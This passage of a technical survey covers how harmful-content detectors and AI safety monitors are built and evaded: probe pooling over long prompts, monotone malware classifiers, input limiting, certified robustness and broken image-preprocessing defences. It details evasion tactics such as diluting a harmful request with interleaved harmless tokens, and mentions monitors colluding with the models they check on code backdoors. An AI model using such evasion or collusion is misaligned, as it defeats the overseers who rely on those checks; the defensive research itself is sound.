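Some harm appears only when segments are read together. Suppose segment A describes the layout of a particular bank and segment B explains how to disable a type of alarm. A belongs in an architect's report and B in a technician's manual, but together they could help a burglar. An OR rule scores each segment separately and flags a document if any score reaches the threshold. If it clears both the report and the manual, A and B must each score below the threshold, so it will also clear a document that combines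 the two. To catch the combination, it would have to flag A or B wherever it appears.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes on conversations of this kind, which begin harmlessly or ambiguously and become malicious over several turns. A maximum over an activation probe's token scores can sometimes catch them, because a token's activations also depend on the text before it. If the monitored model has connected A with B, the activations of later tokens may reflect that. The MultiMax probe they propose could also help. It takes a separate maximum for each of several learned scores and adds the maxima, so A could raise one score and B another, and the sum could cross the threshold even if neither score would alone.

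A segment boundary can also cut a harmful passage in two, leaving too little evidence on either side. Overlapping segments reduce this risk. If segments are *w* words long and a new one starts every *s* words, any passage of up to *w* − *s* + 1 words fits entirely within at least one segment. Starting a 512-word segment every 256 words covers passages of up to 257 words, but doubles the number of checks compared with segments that don't overlap.

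### Averages over short windows

Windowed pooling slides a short window along the text, averages the token scores inside it at each position and takes the highest average. Dilution then depends on the length of the window instead of the length of the input. A 100-token window that contains all 50 harmful tokens from the earlier example averages 2.0 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or a million.

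Kramár and colleagues also tested the highest value of an exponential moving average, which gives half the weight to the current token, a quarter to the one before, and so on. The table shows the pooled scores for prompts of three lengths, each containing the 50 harmful tokens in a row. The last column is for a harmless text in which one token scores +5 by mistake.

| Pooling rule | 50 harmful tokens in 100 | In 10,000 | In 1,000,000 | One mistaken token in 10,000 |
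|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Softmax-weighted mean | 4.99 | 3.02 | −0.88 | −0.77 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Highest moving average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Highest 16-token average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.63 |

With a threshold of zero, only the 16-token window gives the right answer in every column. The moving average responds too strongly to a single token and raises a false alarm. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe using the plain mean missed 99 percent of attacks in very long prompts, while one version of MultiMax flagged 82 percent of harmless ones.

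The best window length depends on how long harmful passages are and how much the token scores vary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that averaging a probe's logits over about 16 tokens worked best, and that much longer windows performed worse. Kramár and colleagues use windows of ten tokens and apply attention weights within each one.

Even with windows, a sender can dilute a request from within. If the sender puts ten harmless tokens after each harmful one, a 16-token window contains at most two harmful tokens and averages no more than −0.25. This requires breaking up the request instead of surrounding it with padding, which may make the request harder for the target model to follow. False alarms also still accumulate, because a longer text has more windows. The SWiM probe described in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* replaces the maximum over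 windows with a softmax-weighted average. This reduces the effect of a single unusual window, but a harmful window's weight can again shrink as the number of windows grows.

### Monotone classifiers

*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier as monotone if increasing any of its input features can never lower its output. Suppose each feature is 1 if a program contains a particular item and 0 if it doesn't. Adding content can then only change zeros to ones, which can't lower the classifier's output. If the classifier detects the original program, an attacker can't hide it by adding content, even if they know every detail of the classifier.

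The guarantee requires features that an attacker can easily change in only one direction, if at all. A malware author can easily make a program open extra files but may break it by removing file operations it needs. For digital signatures, Incer and colleagues set the feature to 1 when a particular trusted company has not signed the program, because an attacker can remove a signature but should be unable to obtain one. They dropped features that an attacker can change at will, such as internet addresses, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000.

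They tested the classifier on programs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. At a false positive rate of about 1 percent, it detected 61.9 percent of malware, compared with 74.6 percent for an ordinary classifier that used all the features. The loss comes partly from the dropped features and partly from the monotone constraint, but the comparison does not show how much comes from each.

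In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) build monotone classifiers from non-negative weights. The simplest version adds up the weights of the features that are present and raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. Since no weight is negative, no feature can count as evidence that an input is harmless. Harmless training examples still help to set the threshold. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the share of initially detected malware or spam that escaped detection after an attacker added content.

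| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | Non-negative accuracy | Escaped the ordinary detector | Escaped the non-negative detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Malware classifier using six-byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 0% |

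Attacks on the ordinary detectors needed little added content. Seven added words were enough to get every message past the 2006 spam filter, and four were enough for the 2007 filter.

The loss of accuracy is sometimes smaller. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) trained a non-negative network on Android apps, and no malicious app evaded detection through added features. The network missed 6.29 percent of malware, the same share as an ordinary network. Its false positive rate was 0.75 percent, up from 0.21 percent for the ordinary network, which would still mean more than three times as many false alarms.

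The few programs that escaped the non-negative MalConv show how the guarantee can fail. MalConv fills the unused space after a short program with a padding value. The network had learned to raise the score slightly for this value, probably because malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter. Appended content, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) argues that non-negative weights cannot make MalConv monotone, because it first converts each byte into a list of learned numbers. Attacks in other studies have also evaded it with appended content, so the 0.6 percent figure applies to one attack and is not a proven limit. The guarantee does hold for the six-byte sequences, since appending content never removes a sequence already in the file.

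Monotonicity does not protect against attackers who remove or rewrite suspicious content. They can also pack a program, compressing or encrypting it so that its original bytes no longer appear in the file. Fleshman and colleagues leave packing out of their tests. Incer and colleagues use a feature that records whether a program is packed, but assume that attackers who already use packing will not give it up. The guarantee also does not cover malware that the classifier missed in the first place, including new kinds. Incer and colleagues trained a monotone classifier on data up to March 2013. It detected 57 percent of malware in the scans that followed, but only 44 percent in June 2014, even though its false positive rate had risen from 1.0 to 4.6 percent.

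The assumptions about what attackers can change may also be wrong. Microsoft, which added monotone models to its antivirus service in late 2018, reports that some malware makers obtained trusted signing certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses. Its monotone models therefore ignore certificates.

These models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones, so Microsoft runs the two kinds together. Incer and colleagues tested a similar combination, which flags a program if either classifier does. A monotone classifier that detected 56 percent of malware and an ordinary one that detected 69 percent together detected 73 percent, and adding content to the malware could not hide the 56 percent that the monotone classifier detected. Their false positive rates were 0.56 and 0.79 percent separately and 1.10 percent together, which is less than the sum of 1.35 percent because some harmless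 programs set off both.

Guard models for text usually lack this protection. Fleshman and colleagues explain that non-negative weights no longer protect a classifier when a softmax compares several classes, because an attacker can lower the probability of "cat" by adding evidence for "potato" while leaving the evidence for "cat" in place. Similarly, text that raises a guard model's safe logit can lower its margin without changing the unsafe logit.

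Monotone classifiers also make some false alarms permanent. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies them to the log of a running program, where each new line can raise the probability of malware but never lower it. This lets the detector act before the program finishes, but later harmless behaviour can't cancel a mistaken alarm. The same rule would suit text poorly because context can make a passage harmless. A monotone filter that flags instructions for making a bomb would also have to flag a court judgment that quotes them in full.

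## What limits on the input can guarantee, and what no detector can

A monotone classifier's guarantee comes from restricting what the detector may learn. Developers can also use input limiting, which restricts the range, length, resolution or kind of information that the detector receives. Clipping pixel values to their valid range is a mild example, and replacing a document with the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions would be a severe one. If the limit is severe enough, developers can test every possible input to the detector, but the limit may also remove the evidence of harm.

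### Counting the possible inputs

Twenty yes-or-no answers make a 20-bit summary, which has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible values. If the detector always gives the same output for the same input, running it once on each value gives a complete list of its verdicts, so an attacker can't find a value that the test missed. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The table shows how quickly exhaustive testing becomes impractical.

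| Input | Possible values | Time at 1,000 checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20-bit summary | about 10^6 | 17 minutes |
| Two tokens | 10^10 | 116 days |
| Three tokens | 10^15 | 32,000 years |
| 1,000 tokens | 10^5,000 | 10^4,997 seconds |
| Colour image of 32 by 32 pixels | about 10^7,398 | about 10^7,395 seconds |

Someone also has to decide the right verdict for each value, which takes more work than running the detector. At 30 seconds each, a million summaries would take one person about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

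The test covers only what happens after the input has been limited. If a language model writes the 20-bit summary, that model still reads the full document, and a sender can try to trick it into giving twenty harmless answers. The guarantee extends to the whole system only if the limiting step is simple enough to verify separately, such as a form with fixed choices. A detector that remembers earlier inputs also needs testing on sequences. A sequence of two 20-bit summaries has about 10^12 possible combinations.

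### What a limit removes

Processing an input cannot add information about its label. Suppose a detector does well on summaries. A detector with the full input could compute the same summary and then copy the first detector's verdict, so the best possible detector for full inputs is at least as good as the best possible one for summaries. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality,

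I(Y; T(X)) ≤ I(Y; X),

where X is the input, Y its label and T the limit. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

A detector can't distinguish a harmful input from a harmless one if both produce the same summary. With 10^5,000 possible texts and about a million summaries, an average of about 10^4,994 texts share each summary. Most of those texts are gibberish, but realistic messages can share a summary too. Suppose 1,000 harmless messages and 10 harmful ones arrive each day with the same summary. The detector can either raise 1,000 false alarms or miss 10 harmful messages, and more training won't give it a better option.

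However, the inequality compares the best possible detectors, and trained detectors fall well short of those. Limiting the input can improve a trained detector by removing details that cause errors or that an attacker would exploit. Whether this gain outweighs the lost evidence depends on the task.

Participants in an online forum discussed this trade-off for monitors that check whether a model is helping someone with biological weapons. One suggestion was that some monitors could ignore images the user uploads, since dangerous text in the model's answer should usually be recognisable without them. An attacker could then no longer mislead those monitors by altering pixels. But if a user uploads a photograph of two flasks and the model answers "the one on the left", the answer means little without the photograph.

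The same discussion mentioned monitors that might collude with the model they watch. If a monitor checks code for backdoors (weaknesses planted on purpose), hiding the original programming task from it gives the two models less information to coordinate with. But this also makes honest checking harder, because a monitor that doesn't know what the code is for may not be able to tell when it's wrong.

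### Overseers who see only small pieces

Another option is to keep the whole input but show each overseer only a small part of it. Paul Christiano develops this idea in *Universality and security amplification* for groups of people, or of AI systems trained to act like them, who answer queries together. He worries about inputs that reliably make a careful person behave badly, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding overseers doesn't help if they all read the same argument, because they all fail together. Security amplification means combining many overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

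The group breaks each query into simpler ones until each is too simple to contain an attack. To measure complexity, Christiano imagines a well-meaning person generating queries at random. If this process produces the query Q with probability μ(Q), the complexity of Q is −log μ(Q). Using base 2, a query with a one-in-a-million probability has a complexity of about 20 bits.

Each subquery has to be simpler than the query it comes from. Christiano counts a query as simpler the more likely a certain random process is to produce it. Half the time, this process picks a random query and then one of the N subqueries that arise in answering it. The question "When did this event happen?" could arise from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Its probability is therefore at least the combined probability of all the larger queries it could come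 from, divided by 2N. It is simpler than a particular larger query if that query accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the combined probability. With 16 subqueries per query, the threshold is 1/32, so each subquery has to leave out about 5 bits about where it came from. The method therefore depends on hiding context from the overseers. Christiano calls this definition of complexity provisional and expects a better one to replace it.

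He also estimates how much testing is feasible. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. He suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks will find them between 10 and 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, and concludes that testers could check the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He would feel fairly safe relying on 10^8 queries to contain no attack and quite unsafe relying on 10^30. These numbers are intuitions, and they would allow only very short text inputs. If every combination of tokens counts equally, 10^8 possibilities amount to fewer than two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and 10^30 amount to six.

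Christiano credits Wei Dai with the objection that some skills can't be broken into pieces. A translator, for example, may need to read a whole sentence to translate it. Christiano would break up the task anyway and accept a worse translation. After enough rounds of this, the group might no longer know French and could only suggest using a dictionary. He calls this an "impoverished overseer", able to answer only roughly the billion most common queries, and leaves open whether many such overseers could still solve hard problems together.

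Judging harm may be like translation in this respect, since some harm appears only when pieces are read together, as with the bank's layout and the alarm instructions. The group would have to connect such pieces without showing any one member too much at once.

A group can also go wrong even when each member behaves well. In Christiano's example, one member answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour is best according to that answer. Each task seems harmless, but together they can lead the group to act on a flawed description of the user's wishes instead of letting the user correct it. He considers this an open theoretical problem.

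### Randomised smoothing

A certificate proves that a detector's output is the same for every input in a stated set, without anyone testing each input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by adding random noise. Their method runs any classifier on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer.

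Suppose the classifier gives class A with probability p_A on noisy copies, and no other class with probability above p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed answer stays at A for any change to the input shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

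With two classes, this works because it holds even in the worst case, which is the classifier that a change could fool most easily among those that answer A on 90 percent of the noisy copies. Its boundary is flat, at right angles to the change, and 1.28 standard deviations from the original input, a distance of 0.64. Moving the input 0.3 towards this boundary lowers the share of copies on A's side from 90 to 75 percent, and the share reaches 50 percent only after a move of 0.64. Every other classifier with the same p_A is at least as stable. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

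A certified radius of 0.64 is far smaller than the change a saturating input makes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Changing each by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by 0.3 × √3,072, or 16.6, which is 26 times the radius. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only 0.012, or about 3 of the 255 brightness steps. The certificate therefore does not show how the classifier would respond to a glaring light or a fully white image.

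Sampling also limits the radius. The method estimates p_A from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, it can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ with 99.9 percent confidence. A radius of 16.6 would require a σ of about 4.4, and noise that strong would obscure an image whose values range from 0 to 1.

Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49 percent of ImageNet test photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 12 percent at a radius of 3. The stronger noise used for the larger radius reduced ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 percent. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds and 100 noisy copies, but the method declined to answer for 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause more of these close votes, and the operator must again choose between failing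 open and failing closed.

A certificate also doesn't establish that the answer is correct. If a classifier labels every noisy copy of a meaningless white image "safe", the method certifies "safe" with the largest radius that sampling allows.

### Interval bounds and certified low confidence

A useful certificate for unfamiliar inputs would guarantee that the classifier's confidence stays low. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) prove such limits in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* with interval bound propagation. This method replaces each input value with a range and calculates how far each number inside the network could vary as a result.

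Suppose two pixel values, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. If a unit computes 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.1, its value is largest when *x*₁ is highest and *x*₂ is lowest, which gives 2(0.6) − 3(0.1) + 0.1 = 1.0. Its smallest value is 2(0.4) − 3(0.3) + 0.1 = 0. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of the unit's output, which the next layer uses in the same calculation.

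These ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide. If two units both copy *x*₁, their difference is always zero, but the interval method treats them as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up over many layers until the bound is useless.

At the last layer, the method calculates an upper limit u_kl on how far the logit of class *k* can exceed that of class *l*. The confidence in class *k* is then at most

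1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−u_kl) over the other classes).

With ten classes and every limit equal to 1, this gives 1/(1 + 9e^(−1)), or 23 percent. With every limit equal to 10, it gives 99.96 percent, which guarantees almost nothing.

Ordinary networks have upper limits on confidence that are far too high, so Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to lower them. They show it labelled ordinary images and images from a varied collection of 50 million, and penalise high limits for the second group. In one example, a classifier of ten kinds of object receives a picture of a chimpanzee, which is none of these. The certificate guarantees a confidence below 22.7 percent for every version of the picture in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

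The guaranteed AUROC summarises many such certificates. It is calculated as if each unfamiliar image reached the highest confidence its certificate allows. The table compares it with the AUROC on unaltered images and under the strongest attacks tried.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Largest change per value | Unaltered AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
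| House numbers (SVHN) | Objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The guarantee is strong only when the two kinds of image are easy to tell apart. For the letters, the true worst case is between 0.03 and 0.54, and neither the attacks nor the proof can narrow that range. Certification did not reduce accuracy much. The house-number classifier was right on 96.3 percent of ordinary images, slightly more than a normally trained network.

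For CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the worst-case penalty to only the easiest 80 percent of unfamiliar training images. The collection still contained pictures of the ten familiar objects, so penalising confidence on every image in it also made the network less confident about genuine CIFAR-10 images.

Unlike the smoothing radius above, these ranges can include large changes. A change of 0.3 to every value of a 28 by 28 digit image has a Euclidean length of 8.4. But the ranges can't cover every possible image, because they would then include the familiar ones, and a classifier certified to have low confidence on all of them could never be confident. The certificates also cover only the neighbourhoods of images for which someone has computed them, so a new kind of unfamiliar input might still receive high confidence.

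Meinke and Hein's earlier density method guarantees low confidence far from the training data, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it gave no useful guarantee for the small per-pixel changes they tested. Guarantees far from the data and guarantees for small per-pixel changes cover different regions, and an unfamiliar image can lie outside both.

### Activation monitors with a limit on false alarms

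Interval bounds can also prove that a monitor will not raise certain false alarms. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, applies these bounds to networks for self-driving cars. The simplest monitor records the lowest and highest value that each chosen neuron takes on the training images, then raises an alarm if any of these neurons takes a value outside its range while the car drives.

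Small changes in daylight can cause false alarms. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 during training and reaches 3.15 on a slightly brighter afternoon. The basic monitor raises an alarm even though the road is the same. Cheng's version calculates how far the output could move if every value in a training image changed by up to Δ, and widens the recorded range to match. If the range now extends to 3.4, 3.15 no longer sets off an alarm. Cheng proves that the monitor never raises an alarm for an input if each of its values is within Δ of the corresponding value in a training image. Developers can also measure Δ at a layer inside the network instead of at the pixels.

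On a small laboratory race track, the false positive rate fell from 0.62 to 0.125 percent. At 30 frames a second, that would cut false alarms from about 11 a minute to about 2. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected roughly the same share of unusual scenes, including darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, but gives no detection figures for those scenes and calls the evaluation preliminary.

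The proof does not cover missed detections. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy its guarantee, and Cheng found that some monitors with no false positives hardly raised any alarms. The proof also does not rule out false alarms on ordinary scenes that differ from every training image by more than Δ.

Another version of the monitor records which neurons are above or below a fixed threshold and raises an alarm when that combination did not occur in the training data. In a ReLU network, the combination stops changing once an input is far enough out along a ray. If this final combination occurred in the training data, the monitor raises no alarm, however much larger the input becomes. A monitor that records the range of each neuron's values would raise an alarm if one of those values kept growing.

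### Why robust detection implies robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that rejecting manipulated inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. In the proof, a classifier that can also reject inputs is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

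From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input and, if the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search within ε/2 of it for another input that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of the input found, or a random label if there is none.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The search covers every image within ε/2 of the altered one, including the original, which the detector accepts, so it always finds an accepted image. That image may not be the original, but both are within ε/2 of the altered image, so they are within ε of each other. At that distance, the detector either rejects an image or labels it correctly, so any label the search returns is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain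 number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. A reject option therefore at most doubles the distance a defence can handle, if computing time is unlimited.

The theorem can be used to check published claims. Suppose a paper claims that its CIFAR-10 detector is robust on 90 percent of images when each colour value can change by 8/255. That implies a classifier that is robust on 90 percent at 4/255, but the best classifier at the time reached about 79 percent. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector was said to be robust on 75 percent of images at a Euclidean distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier that is robust on 75 percent at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30 percent at that distance.

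When a publication gave only error rates, he added the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the ordinary classification error, then subtracted the total from 100 percent to get a lower bound on the claim. For instance, rates of 20, 19 and 5 percent give a claim of at least 56 percent. He attributes the implausible results mainly to weak testing, because most of the publications did not use adaptive attacks. Stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

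Results for certified defences, whose claims come with proofs, closely match the theorem. A certified classifier reached 39 percent at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37 percent at 8/255.

The theorem doesn't rule out a fast robust detector, even if no fast robust classifier exists, because the search in the second step would take far too long for a real neural network. Tramèr doubts that extra computing time at this stage would help much, because evidence so far suggests that robustness depends more on the amount of training data.

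The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, a small printed pattern placed in a scene, doesn't meet this requirement. The number of words added as padding doesn't either, because an attacker can add words but can't remove the harmful ones. Counting both additions and deletions would give a proper distance, but 200 deletions could then erase a 200-word request and change the correct label. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out guarantees such as that of monotone classifiers, which holds for any amount of added content.

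### When OOD detection cannot be learned

OOD detectors face a further limit, because unfamiliar inputs are usually missing from the training data. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study a learner that sees only familiar examples and chooses a detector from a fixed family. They call OOD detection learnable if, for every source of unfamiliar inputs under consideration, the learner's error approaches that of the best detector in the family as the number of examples grows.

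Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail if they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose each input is a single number. Familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones from 0.8 to 1.8, so a fifth of each kind falls between 0.8 and 1. If 10 percent of all inputs are unfamiliar, accepting everything in the overlap misclassifies 2 percent of all inputs, and rejecting it misclassifies 18 percent. If 90 percent are unfamiliar, the two error rates swap. The training data look the same in both situations, so there is no way to learn from them which rule is better.

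Learning can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over two stretches, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and each detector in the family accepts one unbroken stretch. Let 90 percent of inputs be unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs all lie above 5, accepting everything from 0 to 3 causes no errors. If they lie between 1 and 2, the same rule is wrong 90 percent of the time, and accepting only 0 to 1 would reduce the errors to 5 percent. The training data are the same in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any family of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs, no learner succeeds against every possible source of unfamiliar inputs.

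These results don't rule out learning in narrower settings, where only some kinds of unfamiliar input can occur. They also don't apply directly to methods that train on examples of unfamiliar images, such as Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, although those examples can't represent everything the detector may later receive.

Fang and colleagues also prove that OOD detection is learnable when there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap and a rich enough family of detectors. The learner can then accept the inputs it has seen and reject all others. This would be practical for 20-bit summaries. If 50,000 of the million possible summaries were familiar and equally common, a million training examples would almost certainly include them all. There are finitely many digital photographs too, but almost every new one differs from all earlier ones, so the detector would reject nearly everything.

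Limiting the input can make the number of possible inputs small enough for this kind of learning, but it also makes overlap more likely. Two different documents may have the same 20-bit summary, and if only one is familiar, the learner faces the same problem as in the first example.

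## Experiments on cleaning images before classification

A preprocessing defence transforms an input before classification to remove whatever an attacker has added. If *g* is the transformation and *f* the classifier, the system returns f(g(*x*)) instead of f(*x*). Like the input limits above, most such transformations discard information, but they leave far too many possible images to test one by one, so developers have to estimate how well the defences work by attacking them. The first estimates were encouraging, but most proved far too high once attackers took the transformation into account.

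### Reducing colour depth and smoothing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) starts from the observation that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs. One of its transformations reduces colour depth. A standard image stores each colour value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to *i* bits, the system multiplies it by (2^*i* − 1), rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by (2^*i* − 1).

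With 3 bits, the multiplier is 7. Suppose an attacker adds 0.03 to two pixel values:

| Original value | Attacked value | Original after reduction | Attacked after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 4/7, or 0.571 | 4/7, or 0.571 |
| 0.63 | 0.66 | 4/7, or 0.571 | 5/7, or 0.714 |

The reduction erases the first change, but it enlarges the second from 0.03 to 0.143 because the value crosses a rounding boundary. If pixel values were spread evenly, a change of 0.03 would cross a boundary about a fifth of the time, but an attacker who knows where the boundaries are can concentrate on pixels with values near them. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an image made of the values 0.49 and 0.51 looks uniformly grey to a person, but 1-bit reduction turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

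One bit per pixel is enough for MNIST, because its handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 99.43 to 99.33 percent. A pixel value below 0.2 or above 0.8 stays on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off even if it changes by 0.3.

Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. Against these, Xu and colleagues use a median filter, which removes isolated specks by replacing each pixel value with the median of a small neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, a filter with a 2 by 2 window raised accuracy from 2 to 77 percent on images from eleven attacks, but lowered it from 94.8 to 89.3 percent on ordinary images.

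### Comparing predictions before and after

Xu and colleagues classify both the original image and its transformed versions, and treat disagreement as a sign of an attack, rather than relying on either transformation alone. They measure disagreement between the original and a transformed version by summing the absolute differences between their softmax outputs, which gives a score from 0 to 2. If a two-class network gives 0.9 and 0.1 before the transformation and 0.2 and 0.8 after it, the score is 1.4. The system takes the highest score over several transformations and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that no more than 5 percent of the ordinary images used for tuning exceeded it.

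The attacks in their main test were not designed to evade the defence. The detector caught 98.2 percent of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 85.9 percent on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4.0, 4.9 and 8.3 percent. It did worst against one of the simplest attacks, which changes every pixel value by the same amount in a single step. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 21 percent of these images. Xu and colleagues suspect that the changes were too large for the detector's transformations, which are suited to small changes.

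A fully saturated image can escape this kind of detector. Colour reduction and median filtering both leave a uniformly white image unchanged, so the predictions before and after are identical and the score is zero, the least suspicious value possible.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) built an attack for this detector in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Like most attacks on images, it follows the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error changes as each pixel value changes. They computed the gradient through both the plain classifier and the median filter. Colour reduction has no useful gradient, so they checked whether each intermediate image still fooled the system after rounding, and restarted the search from many random points.

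The attack succeeded on every image tested. On MNIST, the average change had a Euclidean length of 4.76, compared with 1.38 for attacks on an undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.60, compared with 0.21 for an undefended classifier. A change of 0.60 is about 3 brightness steps per value if spread evenly. The detector's average suspicion score was lower for the CIFAR-10 attack images (0.168) than for the unaltered photographs (0.225).

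Xu and colleagues replied that this attack had targeted an earlier version of their detector, with a threshold of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68 percent of images against their MNIST detector, which had a threshold of 0.0029. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced suspicious-looking digits. When they clipped its changes to 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded 1 percent of the time. A clipped attack is likely to be weaker than one designed for that limit, so the 1 percent figure may understate how often an attack could succeed.

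### Compression, resizing and rebuilt images

JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern, rounding the finest most heavily. Small adversarial changes often consist of fine detail, so compression removes some of them. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG compression with colour reduction, random cropping and two more elaborate methods on ImageNet photographs. One, total variance minimisation, drops half the pixels at random and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the whole picture from a collection of a million 5 by 5 pixel patches of clean images.

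Guo and colleagues considered median filtering a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They argued that a strong transformation should be random and have no usable gradient, which is partly why they favoured the last two methods.

In the hardest test, the attacker had access to the classifier, which had been retrained on transformed images, but didn't know about the transformation. The attacks changed each image by 6 percent of its Euclidean length. Depending on the attack, accuracy was 41 to 50 percent with cropping, 31 to 48 percent with total variance minimisation, and 31 to 40 percent with quilting. JPEG compression and colour reduction did poorly in this test. When the attacker had only an ordinary network to develop attacks on, a combination of cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting kept accuracy at about 71 percent.

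*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) uses only random resizing and placement. It enlarges a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. Attacks that refine an image over many steps often failed when the position changed, even in a test with only four possible positions. A team that combined this method with an adversarially trained classifier, one trained to label attacked images correctly, came second among the defences in the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

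The strongest attack in the original tests optimised an image against a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8 percent. The defence's designers dismissed an attack using many more sizes and positions as "computationally impossible".

### How a transformation hides the gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain why results like these were too favourable. The transformations made the gradient useless to standard attacks, but images that would fool the classifier still existed close to the originals. They call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three ways it arises.

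In the 3-bit example, rounding turns every pixel value between 0.5 and about 0.643 into 0.571. A tiny change to a value of 0.60 therefore has no effect, so the gradient is zero (a "shattered" gradient) and a standard attack stops. But adding 0.05 would take the value past the boundary and raise the output to 0.714.

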